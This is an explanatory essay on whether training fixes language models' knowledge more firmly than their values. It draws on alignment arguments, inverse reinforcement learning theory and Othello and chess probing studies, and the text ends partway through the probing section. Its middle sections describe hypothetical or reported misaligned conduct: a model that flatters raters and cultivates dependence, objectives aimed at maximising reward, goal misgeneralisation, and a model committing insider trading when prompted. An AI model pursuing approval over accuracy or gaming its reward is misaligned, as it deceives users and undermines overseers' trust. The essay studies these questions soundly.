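# How coherent are language models' preferences compared with their representations of the world?

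## Why training might fix a model's knowledge before its values

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, using a very large collection of it, and then train further to act as an assistant. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, are interested in what such a network has learned about the world and what it prefers, if it prefers anything. Its knowledge might include where Paris is or which piece is on which square of a game board. Its preferences concern which outcomes it picks when it has to choose, and whether it keeps picking them. Many alignment researchers expect its knowledge to be much more coherent than its preferences. If they are right, a network could represent the geography of France accurately but have no stable preferences about what happens there.

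Their argument is about how training works, and it predates most of the relevant experiments. Researchers have since looked for representations of maps and board positions inside models and asked models to make many thousands of choices, so the argument can now be tested against the results.

### How models learn, and how researchers examine them

Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* divides training into three phases. In pre-training, the network goes through the entire dataset and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each guess, the training program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the guess was, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower it. This phase uses most of the computing power. Fine-tuning repeats the process on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions that were followed well. In the last phase, reinforcement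 learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. The score an output receives is called its reward.

Training methods vary between laboratories. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic has a written description of the character it wants its model, Claude, to have, and Claude uses that document to write training conversations and rank possible responses. "Scale" refers to the size of a model or the amount of computation used to train it, though some studies use a score for general ability instead.

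As a network processes a sentence, each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read one property from the activations, such as the latitude of a city named in the sentence. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers perform an intervention, in which they edit the activations and check whether the output changes as they would expect if the network used the information. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, compares one such technique to a dial. Researchers contrast examples with and without a trait such as sycophancy, then use the difference to turn the trait up or down.

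Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices, questions that make the model pick one of two outcomes. Several thousand answers give them a set of pairwise preferences that they can check for contradictions. "Preference" here means a pattern in the model's choices, whether or not the model feels anything.

### The underdetermination thesis

The underdetermination thesis holds that many different objectives are consistent with a model's training data and reward, which constrain its knowledge of the world much more tightly. Its best-known statement is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on alignment.

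All training text comes from one world, with one geography and one arithmetic, so sentences about train journeys, phone codes and football tours all carry a little information about where Paris is. Even a false sentence carries some, because something in the world led a person to write it. A model that puts Paris in Spain will predict many of these sentences slightly worse, so its loss will be higher and the next training update will push against the error. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". The correction also fits easily with everything else the model has learned, so training drives very different networks towards the same answer or a narrow range of answers.

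Different objectives can earn the same reward in training. Suppose human raters reward answers they approve of, and one model aims to tell the truth while another aims to write whatever the rater will believe. When the rater knows the answer, both models write the same thing and earn the same reward, so training on these questions favours neither objective. More generally, any objective that earns full reward in training will still earn it after adding a term that equals zero in every training situation, and there are infinitely many such terms. Yudkowsky makes this point about utility functions, which assign higher numbers to preferred outcomes. He writes that the choice among them has "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", where a fixpoint is a set of goals that an agent would keep after examining them. Theorists have also proved results about how far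 behaviour can reveal an objective.

The same argument applies to beliefs. If a model with an otherwise accurate picture of the world had one false belief about a village that no training text mentions, its loss would be the same. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that two networks can perform equally well on the training set, compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new cases. That point applies to knowledge as well as goals. Counting the candidates that fit the data is therefore not enough to support the thesis, which also needs a reason why gaps in knowledge tend to close while gaps in objectives stay open.

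Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, offers one explanation in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and that a simple structure underlies those lessons, as arithmetic underlies sums about bags of apples. Systems with different starting points therefore tend to converge on good reasoning. But this leaves "a free parameter", which is what the system is optimising for, and Soares sees no comparable pull towards a particular goal.

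A second reason is that a capable model can keep correcting its false beliefs after training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the AI company Goodfire, imagines a model that has picked up a bad habit from a fluke in its data: it expects the answer to any logarithm problem to begin with the digit 2. Eventually two results contradict each other, or a simulated bridge behaves absurdly in a storm, and a capable model traces the error to the habit and stops relying on it. A false belief about the unmentioned village would also cause trouble the first time the model had to plan a trip there. The post then imagines a model that was supposed to learn to value niceness but, because flattery sometimes scored well with the raters, learned to value seeming nice and making people dependent on it. This model may notice the desire too, but whether it tries to remove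 it depends on what it already values, because a slightly wrong value doesn't lead to contradictions or absurd results in the way a false belief does.

The Goodfire post and *AGI Ruin* both mix the underdetermination argument with a second one, that the reward singles out the wrong objective. Human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, and Yudkowsky concludes that a model that learns faithfully from their feedback also learns the mistakes. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* goes further and expects the intended objective to lose to the objective of getting reward at every opportunity. This second argument may be right, but it implies that the reward does determine an objective. The distinction affects how to interpret experiments. If separate training runs all produced the same unintended preference, that would be bad news for safety but also evidence against underdetermination.

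Supporters of the thesis mostly cite human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured reproductive success throughout human history, yet it produced a species that can reach the Moon but also invented contraception. Soares treats this as the central analogy. It is a single case, and selection acting on genomes differs a good deal from a program adjusting a network's weights after every batch of text.

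### The opposing case

People who hold this thesis often summarise it as "capabilities generalise further than alignment". Beren Millidge argued the reverse in a 2024 essay, *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Text contains a lot of information about human values, because people often write about what is fair, cruel or worth wanting. A model that failed to grasp that people resent betrayal would predict novels and court reports badly, so learning to predict text improves a model's knowledge of human values as well as its knowledge of geography. On Millidge's account, a model learns about human values almost as a by-product of learning about the rest of the world. Later training then has to connect the model's choices to values it already represents, which should take far less information than learning about the world did.

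Several observations support this. The reward models that developers use to score outputs are often tiny, sometimes a single linear layer on top of a large network, and they work reasonably well without much effort. Judging is also generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and people criticise outcomes far more readily than they bring them about. A judge in doubt can assume the worst and will usually do fine, whereas an agent in doubt has to explore in the right places. Millidge adds that young children know what they want well before they can get it.

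These pieces of evidence are not equally strong. Children know what they want, but that is little evidence of how easily a learner adopts someone else's wants. The small reward model is better evidence, since it suggests that the large network underneath had already learned most of what the reward model needs. But the small layer still learns from ratings, so it picks up any errors in them. Millidge grants that a model which optimises directly against its reward model may find weak points in it, and admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in a system that acts rather than judges.

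More recent work also gives the optimists some support. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because its training includes human text. A May 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that a model generalises better from alignment training if it is first taught the content of its specification, the document that describes how it should behave. This is roughly what one would expect if knowledge can anchor values. In the *Utility Engineering* experiments, models' choices between outcomes grew more orderly with scale.

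Another example can support either side. The post *Alignment will happen by default* quotes an experiment in which a model's rate of insider trading fell to nearly 0% when its standing instructions strongly discouraged the misconduct and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. The post takes this to mean that the model behaves well once it knows what people want. But the result could equally mean that training didn't settle whether the model itself values avoiding such misconduct.

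Defenders of the thesis usually answer most of this evidence by saying that knowing what people value is different from wanting it. Soares made this point before the results came in, and listed findings that would not change his mind, including language models handling moral dilemmas as well as other questions. The point is fair, since a moral dilemma with an accepted answer tests knowledge, but it makes the view hard to check. Soares concedes that people who are sceptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late, because he expects little new evidence before then. Only experiments on what models choose and do can bear on the dispute.

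### Where the two sides part

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the two slogans and finds a sense in which each is right. The optimists are right in that people can have preferences about things far beyond their abilities. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. Similarly, a model that had really taken on human preferences would apply them even to situations that nobody yet knows how to bring about.

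Pessimists question whether a motive that looks sound today would survive a long run of discoveries that change what the system can do and how it thinks. Byrnes breaks open-ended discovery into generating ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building on those. Failed experiments and inconsistencies reveal which beliefs and plans to reject. This works as well in biotechnology as it did in seventeenth-century physics, but no experiment can show whether an outcome is good.

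The outcome therefore depends heavily on supervision. If people take part in every step, they can say what they want each time a new option appears. This is close to how people used language models when Byrnes wrote. A system that makes discoveries alone for long periods has only its original motives, and its own interpretation of them, to guide it. Byrnes expects developers to build such systems eventually and leans towards pessimism, but states considerable uncertainty.

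Experiments on current language models cannot settle what would happen to a system of that kind, but they can test the underlying premise that today's training fixes what a model knows more firmly than what it prefers.

### What each view predicts

If the underdetermination thesis is right, probes should recover board positions, places and dates from a model's activations, and intervening on those representations should change the output in the expected way. Models trained from different random seeds should come to agree about facts, and larger models should agree more closely. Their preferences should vary more, shifting with the wording of a question, the character the model plays, or the seed.

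Under this thesis, any one model's preferences could still be consistent. Each of Yudkowsky's many fixpoints is coherent, so two models could each rank a list of outcomes consistently but in different orders. Both camps can therefore accept that one large model has consistent preferences. They disagree about whether the same preferences would reappear under a new prompt or after a new training run.

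If Millidge is right that models learn values from text as they learn geography, then models trained on similar text should arrive at similar values, recognisably close to human ones, and the resemblance should improve with scale as factual knowledge does. Their preferences should stay the same when questions are reworded. The preferences should also affect how models carry out tasks, since a preference that appears only in answers to questionnaires might just be knowledge about people.

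Both camps assume that models learn the world well. A network that gave correct answers without an accurate internal representation of the world would weaken that assumption. Researchers also measure knowledge and values differently. A researcher who probes a model for the latitude of Paris can look up the true value, while one who asks it to choose between two outcomes can check only whether its choices agree with one another. Until researchers test both in the same way, some of the apparent gap between knowledge and values could come from this difference in method.

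## The difference between coherent values and determinate values

A model's values are coherent to the extent that its choices agree with one another, and determinate to the extent that it would make the same choices if the questions were reworded or developers trained it again. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. The underdetermination thesis is only about determinacy.

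### When choices yield a utility function

Decision theorists usually place two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who ranks an apple at least as high as a banana, and a banana at least as high as a cherry, also ranks the apple at least as high as the cherry. When preferences over a finite list meet both conditions, a utility function for them exists. One way to build it is to count, for each outcome, how many outcomes on the list it is at least as good as, itself included. If someone strictly prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, the counts are 3, 2 and 1. No utility function exists for someone who also prefers cherries to apples, because the apple's number would have to be both higher and lower than the cherry's.

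Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, since a person may have no view about some pairs of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that these gaps could be filled without breaking transitivity. Forced choice hides the gaps, because a model with no settled preference between two outcomes must still pick one, and the experimenter records the pick as a preference.

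The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show only the order of the chooser's preferences. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 fit the same choices, so choices between sure outcomes can't show whether the apple is slightly or vastly better than the banana. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. If the chooser is indifferent between a banana for certain and a gamble that gives an apple with probability 0.9 and a cherry otherwise, the banana's utility lies nine tenths of the way from the cherry's to the apple's. Given two further conditions on preferences between gambles, choices of this kind fix the utility function except for its scale and zero point, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Two models whose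 utilities differ only in that way have the same preferences.

Writers on AI often say that an agent with cyclic preferences must lose by its own standards, because a trader could swap its cherry for a banana, the banana for an apple and the apple for a cherry, charging a penny each time. The post *there are no coherence theorems* objects that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor its best-known relatives show that every agent who breaks the axioms follows such a losing strategy. A language model's coherence score therefore describes its choices, not whether it would fare badly without coherence.

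### What it would take for values to be determinate

A model's values can be determinate in three senses. The model may give the same ranking across different wordings and personas (characters that a prompt or further training leads it to play). Developers may get the same ranking when they repeat training on the same data with a new seed, the random starting point of a training run. Or the training signal may give full reward to only one objective.

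These can occur separately. The training signal could favor two objectives equally, yet every run could still end with the same one because networks of that design learn it more easily. A model's preferences could also depend heavily on its persona and still be reproducible across training runs. For example, every seed might produce a network that ranks peace first when it plays a monk and victory first when it plays a general. Rewording a question costs almost nothing, while retraining a large model is very expensive, so evidence about the effects of wording and persona is much easier to get than evidence about differences between training runs.

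Suppose the rater in the previous section's example likes every accurate answer in training and dislikes every false one. The possible answers then receive the following scores under the objectives "be accurate" and "please the rater".

| Answer | Occurs in training | "Be accurate" | "Please the rater" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and pleasing | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| False and unwelcome | Yes | 0 | 0 |
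| Accurate but unwelcome | No | 1 | 0 |
| False but pleasing | No | 0 | 1 |

The two objectives rank every pair in training the same way, but their rankings differ when a model has to choose between an accurate but unwelcome answer and a pleasing but false one. Each objective is a utility function, so a model that follows either has complete and transitive preferences.

Now suppose that a laboratory trains ten models which differ only in seed, and that five follow each objective. None of the ten has a cycle in its preferences, and all of them get full marks on a test of coherence. But only 20 of the 45 possible pairs agree on the split case, so two models drawn at random agree with probability 4/9. If the models had divided nine to one, the probability would be 0.8. The ten could still share the same knowledge, since a model that picks the pleasing falsehood may represent the truth as accurately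 as one that doesn't.

Average agreement depends heavily on the choice of test questions. If only a tenth of the questions involve the split case, average agreement between two random models is 0.9 plus a tenth of 4/9, or about 94%. The models then appear to be near consensus, even though they are evenly divided on the one case where their objectives differ.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the same situation. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both make the same policies (rules for choosing actions) optimal across all the training conditions. An agent trained there may keep its skills in new conditions but use them for a different goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The even split above is a made-up example, but researchers look for real splits by repeating training, as in experiments on the video game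 CoinRun.

Incoherent choices can be just as reproducible. Suppose all ten models always pick the option labelled A. They choose tea over coffee when tea is labelled A, and coffee over tea when the labels are swapped. If apples are labelled A against bananas, bananas against cherries, and cherries against apples, the choices form a cycle. The runs agree perfectly, but no ranking of the drinks or fruits fits the answers. An experimenter who always listed the options alphabetically would miss this, because the models would then choose apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and apples over cherries, which is a coherent ranking.

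### What behaviour reveals about an objective

The idea that many objectives fit the same behaviour can be stated mathematically using inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out an agent's reward function from what it does. The standard setting has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action, the probability of moving from any state to any other. The agent maximises its total reward over time, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

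In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. Take an agent that performs action 1 in every state. Write P₁ for that action's probability table, Pₐ for the table of any alternative a, I for the identity matrix and R for the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

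(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of starting in each state and continuing with action 1. The inequality therefore requires that switching to another action for one step never leads, on average, to more valuable states. Each alternative action adds linear constraints on R, and the rewards that satisfy them all usually form a large region. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every action equally good, including the ones the agent took.

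Some of this freedom is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment from rewards that do so in the environment the observer watched but not in others. Rewards of the first kind, such as (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), differ only in scale and zero point. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose an optimal agent's environments needs only a small number of them to recover any non-constant reward, up to scale and zero point. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show similarly that for agents whose choices are partly random, sufficiently different environments or two different discount factors are enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

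An observer can tell which objective each of the ten finished models follows only by building a situation in which accuracy and approval conflict.

Developers of language models mostly use comparisons between outputs, which can be more informative than watching an agent act. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even when the data are unlimited. Demonstrations by an optimal agent leave a great deal undetermined. For example, they cannot rule out a bonus for entering a state that is offset by a penalty for leaving it.

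Comparisons by a perfectly consistent judge may reveal only the order of the options, as with choices between sure outcomes. If the judge makes mistakes, and makes them more often when the options are closer in value, the comparisons can also reveal how far apart the options are. A judge who prefers one output to another 99% of the time sees a larger difference in value between them than a judge who prefers it 60% of the time. Random utility models, which treat each choice as a comparison of two hidden scores plus independent noise, rely on the same idea. If the noise has one particular form, unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour determine the reward exactly for every step that can occur.

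Training data do not determine the reward for steps that cannot occur in training, and the accurate but unwelcome answer is one of those steps. Skalse and colleagues also prove that much smaller changes in the environment can make a learned reward unreliable. Suppose an action leads to one of two results with equal chances, and the data fix only its average reward. Adding 10 to the reward for one result and subtracting 10 from the other leaves that average unchanged. If the odds later shift to nine to one, the same adjustment changes the average by 8. When the new environment differs enough from the old one, a reward learned from demonstrations is essentially unconstrained there. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads. Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour avoid the problem for steps that were possible in training.

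*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) applies this point to language models and recommends describing all the reward functions that fit a model's behaviour rather than estimating a single one. That seems right, because the number of reward functions matters less than how much they disagree about the situations the model will face. If a thousand reward functions fit its behaviour and all of them favour giving an accurate but unwelcome answer, the model's values still fully determine that choice.

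### Goals and mistakes

Everything so far assumed that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Watching the agent in more environments need not help, because every reward can still be paired with a planner that fits all the observed behaviour.

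Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward together, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any. One gives the agent a reward of 1 for whatever action it actually takes and a planner that maximizes immediate reward. Another reverses both the planner and the reward of the sensible explanation, which adds only a few symbols and so makes it about as long as the original. Under this reversal, an agent that seems to seek accuracy is explained as one that hates accuracy and reliably fails to avoid it.

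When a model gives a pleasing but false answer, it may be competently seeking approval. It may equally be seeking accuracy, with judgement biased towards the rater's beliefs. Both explanations predict the same answer, but they call for different repairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is weaker in some places. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one. They also conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the sensible explanation is longer than the shortest absurd ones. They observe that people routinely agree about one another's wants and errors, which implies that people share assumptions beyond favoring simple explanations. An experimenter who treats a preference for option A as a bias and a preference for saving lives as a value is making a sensible assumption of that kind.

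Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers only behaviour, but researchers can also look inside a network. Even that may not reveal its goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the raw weights could not learn to tell which task a network had learned. The paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly, but tiny networks and weights alone are limited evidence for such a general conclusion. In language models, researchers have found board positions and dates by probing activations rather than weights.

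### What competence reveals about the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a comparable theorem about knowledge, with the opposite result. Any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and an observer can extract this knowledge from the agent's choices alone. The agent acts on a goal it is given, which can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. The goal's depth n is the number of subgoals. The agent can be imperfect, and its failure rate δ limits how far its chance of success may fall below the best achievable.

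The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability, and that an agent can satisfy either of two goals over a hundred presses: the door opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, so its action shows which one that is. The observer can get close to the true probability by raising the threshold until the agent switches goals. This reverses the lottery method for utilities, which uses known probabilities to infer an agent's values from its choices, because here the observer knows the goal and infers the probabilities.

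If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered figure is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with even odds, the probability recovered from a perfect agent at depth 51 has an error of at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that falls 90% short of the best possible success rate if it can handle goals of depth 501. Long-horizon competence therefore requires accurate knowledge even from an agent that usually fails. Rare events are an exception, since an imperfect agent can ignore some of them with little effect on its success rate. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from such agents.

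The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, whose rules never change, and in which every state can be reached from every other. No language model works in an environment like that. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption of full observation and requires success on a narrower range of goals. Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. The researchers caution that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

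The goals come from outside the agent, which matters for the underdetermination thesis. Every sufficiently competent agent in the same environment must represent nearly the same transition probabilities, whatever goals it would choose for itself. Competence therefore constrains an agent's knowledge but leaves its own objective open, much as Yudkowsky and Soares supposed.

The mathematics treats knowledge and values more symmetrically than this suggests. Richens and colleagues describe three problems that involve an environment, a goal and a policy. Planning finds the policy from the other two, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and their theorem finds the environment. Finding the environment requires behaviour under many goals, and finding the goal requires behaviour in many environments. If knowledge ends up more determinate than values, the reason must be that training supplies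 a huge variety of tasks set in one world but perhaps few situations that distinguish one objective from similar ones. The number of such situations is an empirical question, and developers can add more.

Behaviour doesn't determine every kind of knowledge either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from what it does, especially the beliefs about cause and effect that would matter under new conditions. When two things change at the same time, transition probabilities usually don't show which caused the other, so an agent can reach every goal in its present environment without that knowledge. In a related case, a network gives accurate taxi directions through New York from an inaccurate map.

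### Whether a utility function can fit anything

Coherence may seem too easy to achieve to be worth measuring. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent does exactly what it in fact does and 0 to all others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. By this standard, a habit of picking option A is perfectly coherent, because it can be described as a preference for histories full of A's. It may even be possible to assign both a utility function and beliefs about the world to an agent that acts at random.

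The construction succeeds because it assigns each number after the choice is known, so it predicts nothing. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand to assign utilities to outcomes, whatever their label or position in the question, and then testing the fitted utilities on choices left out of the fit. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible patterns of strict choice, of which only 3.6 million correspond to a ranking. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a pattern that fits a ranking about once in ten million attempts. A utility function fitted to 30 of its choices would predict the other 15 no better than chance.

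A fitted function that predicts unseen choices therefore reflects a real regularity, but that regularity may be narrower than it looks. In the accuracy-or-approval example, a function fitted to one model's choices between answers of the kinds seen in training would correctly predict further choices of that sort by all ten models. If the fit also included that model's choice in the split case, the function would predict all of that model's choices but would be wrong about the split case for five of the other nine.

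## Board games: the board state inside Othello-GPT and its successors

Richens and colleagues proved that a competent agent's behaviour contains accurate information about its environment, but their proof doesn't show whether a trained network represents that environment internally and uses the representation. Board games let researchers test both. The first detailed evidence came in 2022, from a small network trained on Othello.

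In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

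### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. They used 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, which symbols stood for neighbouring squares, or that discs had colours.

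The network's top prediction on new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version on data that excluded every game beginning with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate on unseen games rose only to 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. At the best layer, the probes misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% on an untrained network, whose random weights still pass on some information about the moves. This comparison matters because the probes were themselves small neural networks and might have computed the board from traces of the move list. If they had, they should have done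 about as well on the untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used this information by editing it. To change a white disc on E6 to black, for example, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe for E6 classified the disc as black, while trying to leave the rest of the board unchanged. The next layer partly undid the change because it still received information from the earlier moves, so they repeated the edit at every later layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, a 2025 paper on defining the term, notes that editing a single layer also had some effect.

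If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, Li and colleagues took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. Its predictions before the edit averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and for these the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No sequence of moves in the training data could have led to those boards, so the network must have been working out legal moves from its representation of the discs.

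### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. These misread more than 20% of squares at every layer, and they concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the earlier probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. Linear probes read 99.6% of squares correctly when each disc was labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, compared with about 75% when discs were labelled black or white.

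A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. A linear probe cannot express this rule, because a weight that makes "mine" count towards black does so on both players' turns, and on White's turn a "mine" disc is white. Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" also suits the task better, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players and the network can learn it once instead of separately for each colour.

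The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a square's owner by adding one fixed vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc in the same way left an average of 0.02 errors.

High probe accuracy can mislead because much of an Othello board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board a classifier can predict without working out any flips. Given only simple facts about the game, such as whether anyone had played on a square, who had done so and how long ago, the classifier got about 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black and white scored below that, so its accuracy is not evidence that Othello-GPT represents anything beyond where the players had put their discs. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored about 99%, closing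 92% of the gap between the simple classifier and a perfect score, so Othello-GPT does keep track of the flips.

The 2022 error matters for the study of preferences because a researcher who tests for the wrong variable can mistake an orderly representation for a disorderly one, or miss it altogether. In Othello, researchers got the idea for a better variable from the rules and confirmed it against the true board, but those who probe for preferences have no equivalent of the rules or the board.

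### From Othello to chess and larger networks

Random games are unusual training data, and both of these early studies had less success with human games. A version of Othello-GPT trained on about 112,000 championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4% of board squares. It was unclear whether the higher error rates came from human play or from the much smaller number of games.

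Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The larger of two networks had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and learned to predict game records one character at a time. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, all differed from every training game by the tenth turn. Linear probes classified each square as one of 13 possibilities (empty, or any of six kinds of piece on either side) with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

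Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's representation, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. It also blurred the network's representation of other pawns, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

The chess network represented the players' skill as well as the board. A probe of its activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe of an untrained network. Karvonen cut the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9% by subtracting a vector for skill. When games began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, perhaps because random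 openings had led the network to predict the moves of weak players. Karvonen kept the edits small enough for more than 98% of moves to stay legal. The network could therefore use the same knowledge of the rules to play well or badly, depending on the sort of player it was imitating. Although skill is not a preference, a language model's choices could likewise change with the character it plays while its knowledge stays the same.

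Those results date from before 2025 and come from networks far smaller than current language models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven language models, ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on only 2,000 games, with no earlier training on language, they had error rates between 36% and 74%. Larger versions of each model made fewer errors when trained on the same 20,000 games.

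The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. Even after training on all the random games, they failed 2.8% to 6.2% of the time. If errors were independent and each move failed less than 0.1% of the time, two moves would fail less than 0.2% of the time. Single-move accuracy therefore overstates how reliably these models can continue a game.

Yuan and Søgaard also learned a mapping to align one model's activations with another's, then measured how closely the two sets matched. For random games, the similarity scores ranged from 74% to 93% when the mapping was learned from matched positions. That is some evidence that different networks arrive at similar representations, but they list no chance level beside these scores, and a flexible enough mapping can make even unrelated data look alike.

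*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled symbols for the squares. When the directions that represented one board were rotated to match those for the other as closely as possible, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions. Apart from the rotation, the network represented the two boards in nearly the same way.

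### One board or many local rules

These probe results leave open whether the network has a single model of the game or a large collection of narrow rules, each tied to a few squares and right most of the time. Researchers have found rules of this sort in Othello-GPT. One shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when the opponent plays A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it.

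Nanda and colleagues found further evidence of shortcuts. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. Late in a game most squares are full, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler clues may be enough to predict legal moves.

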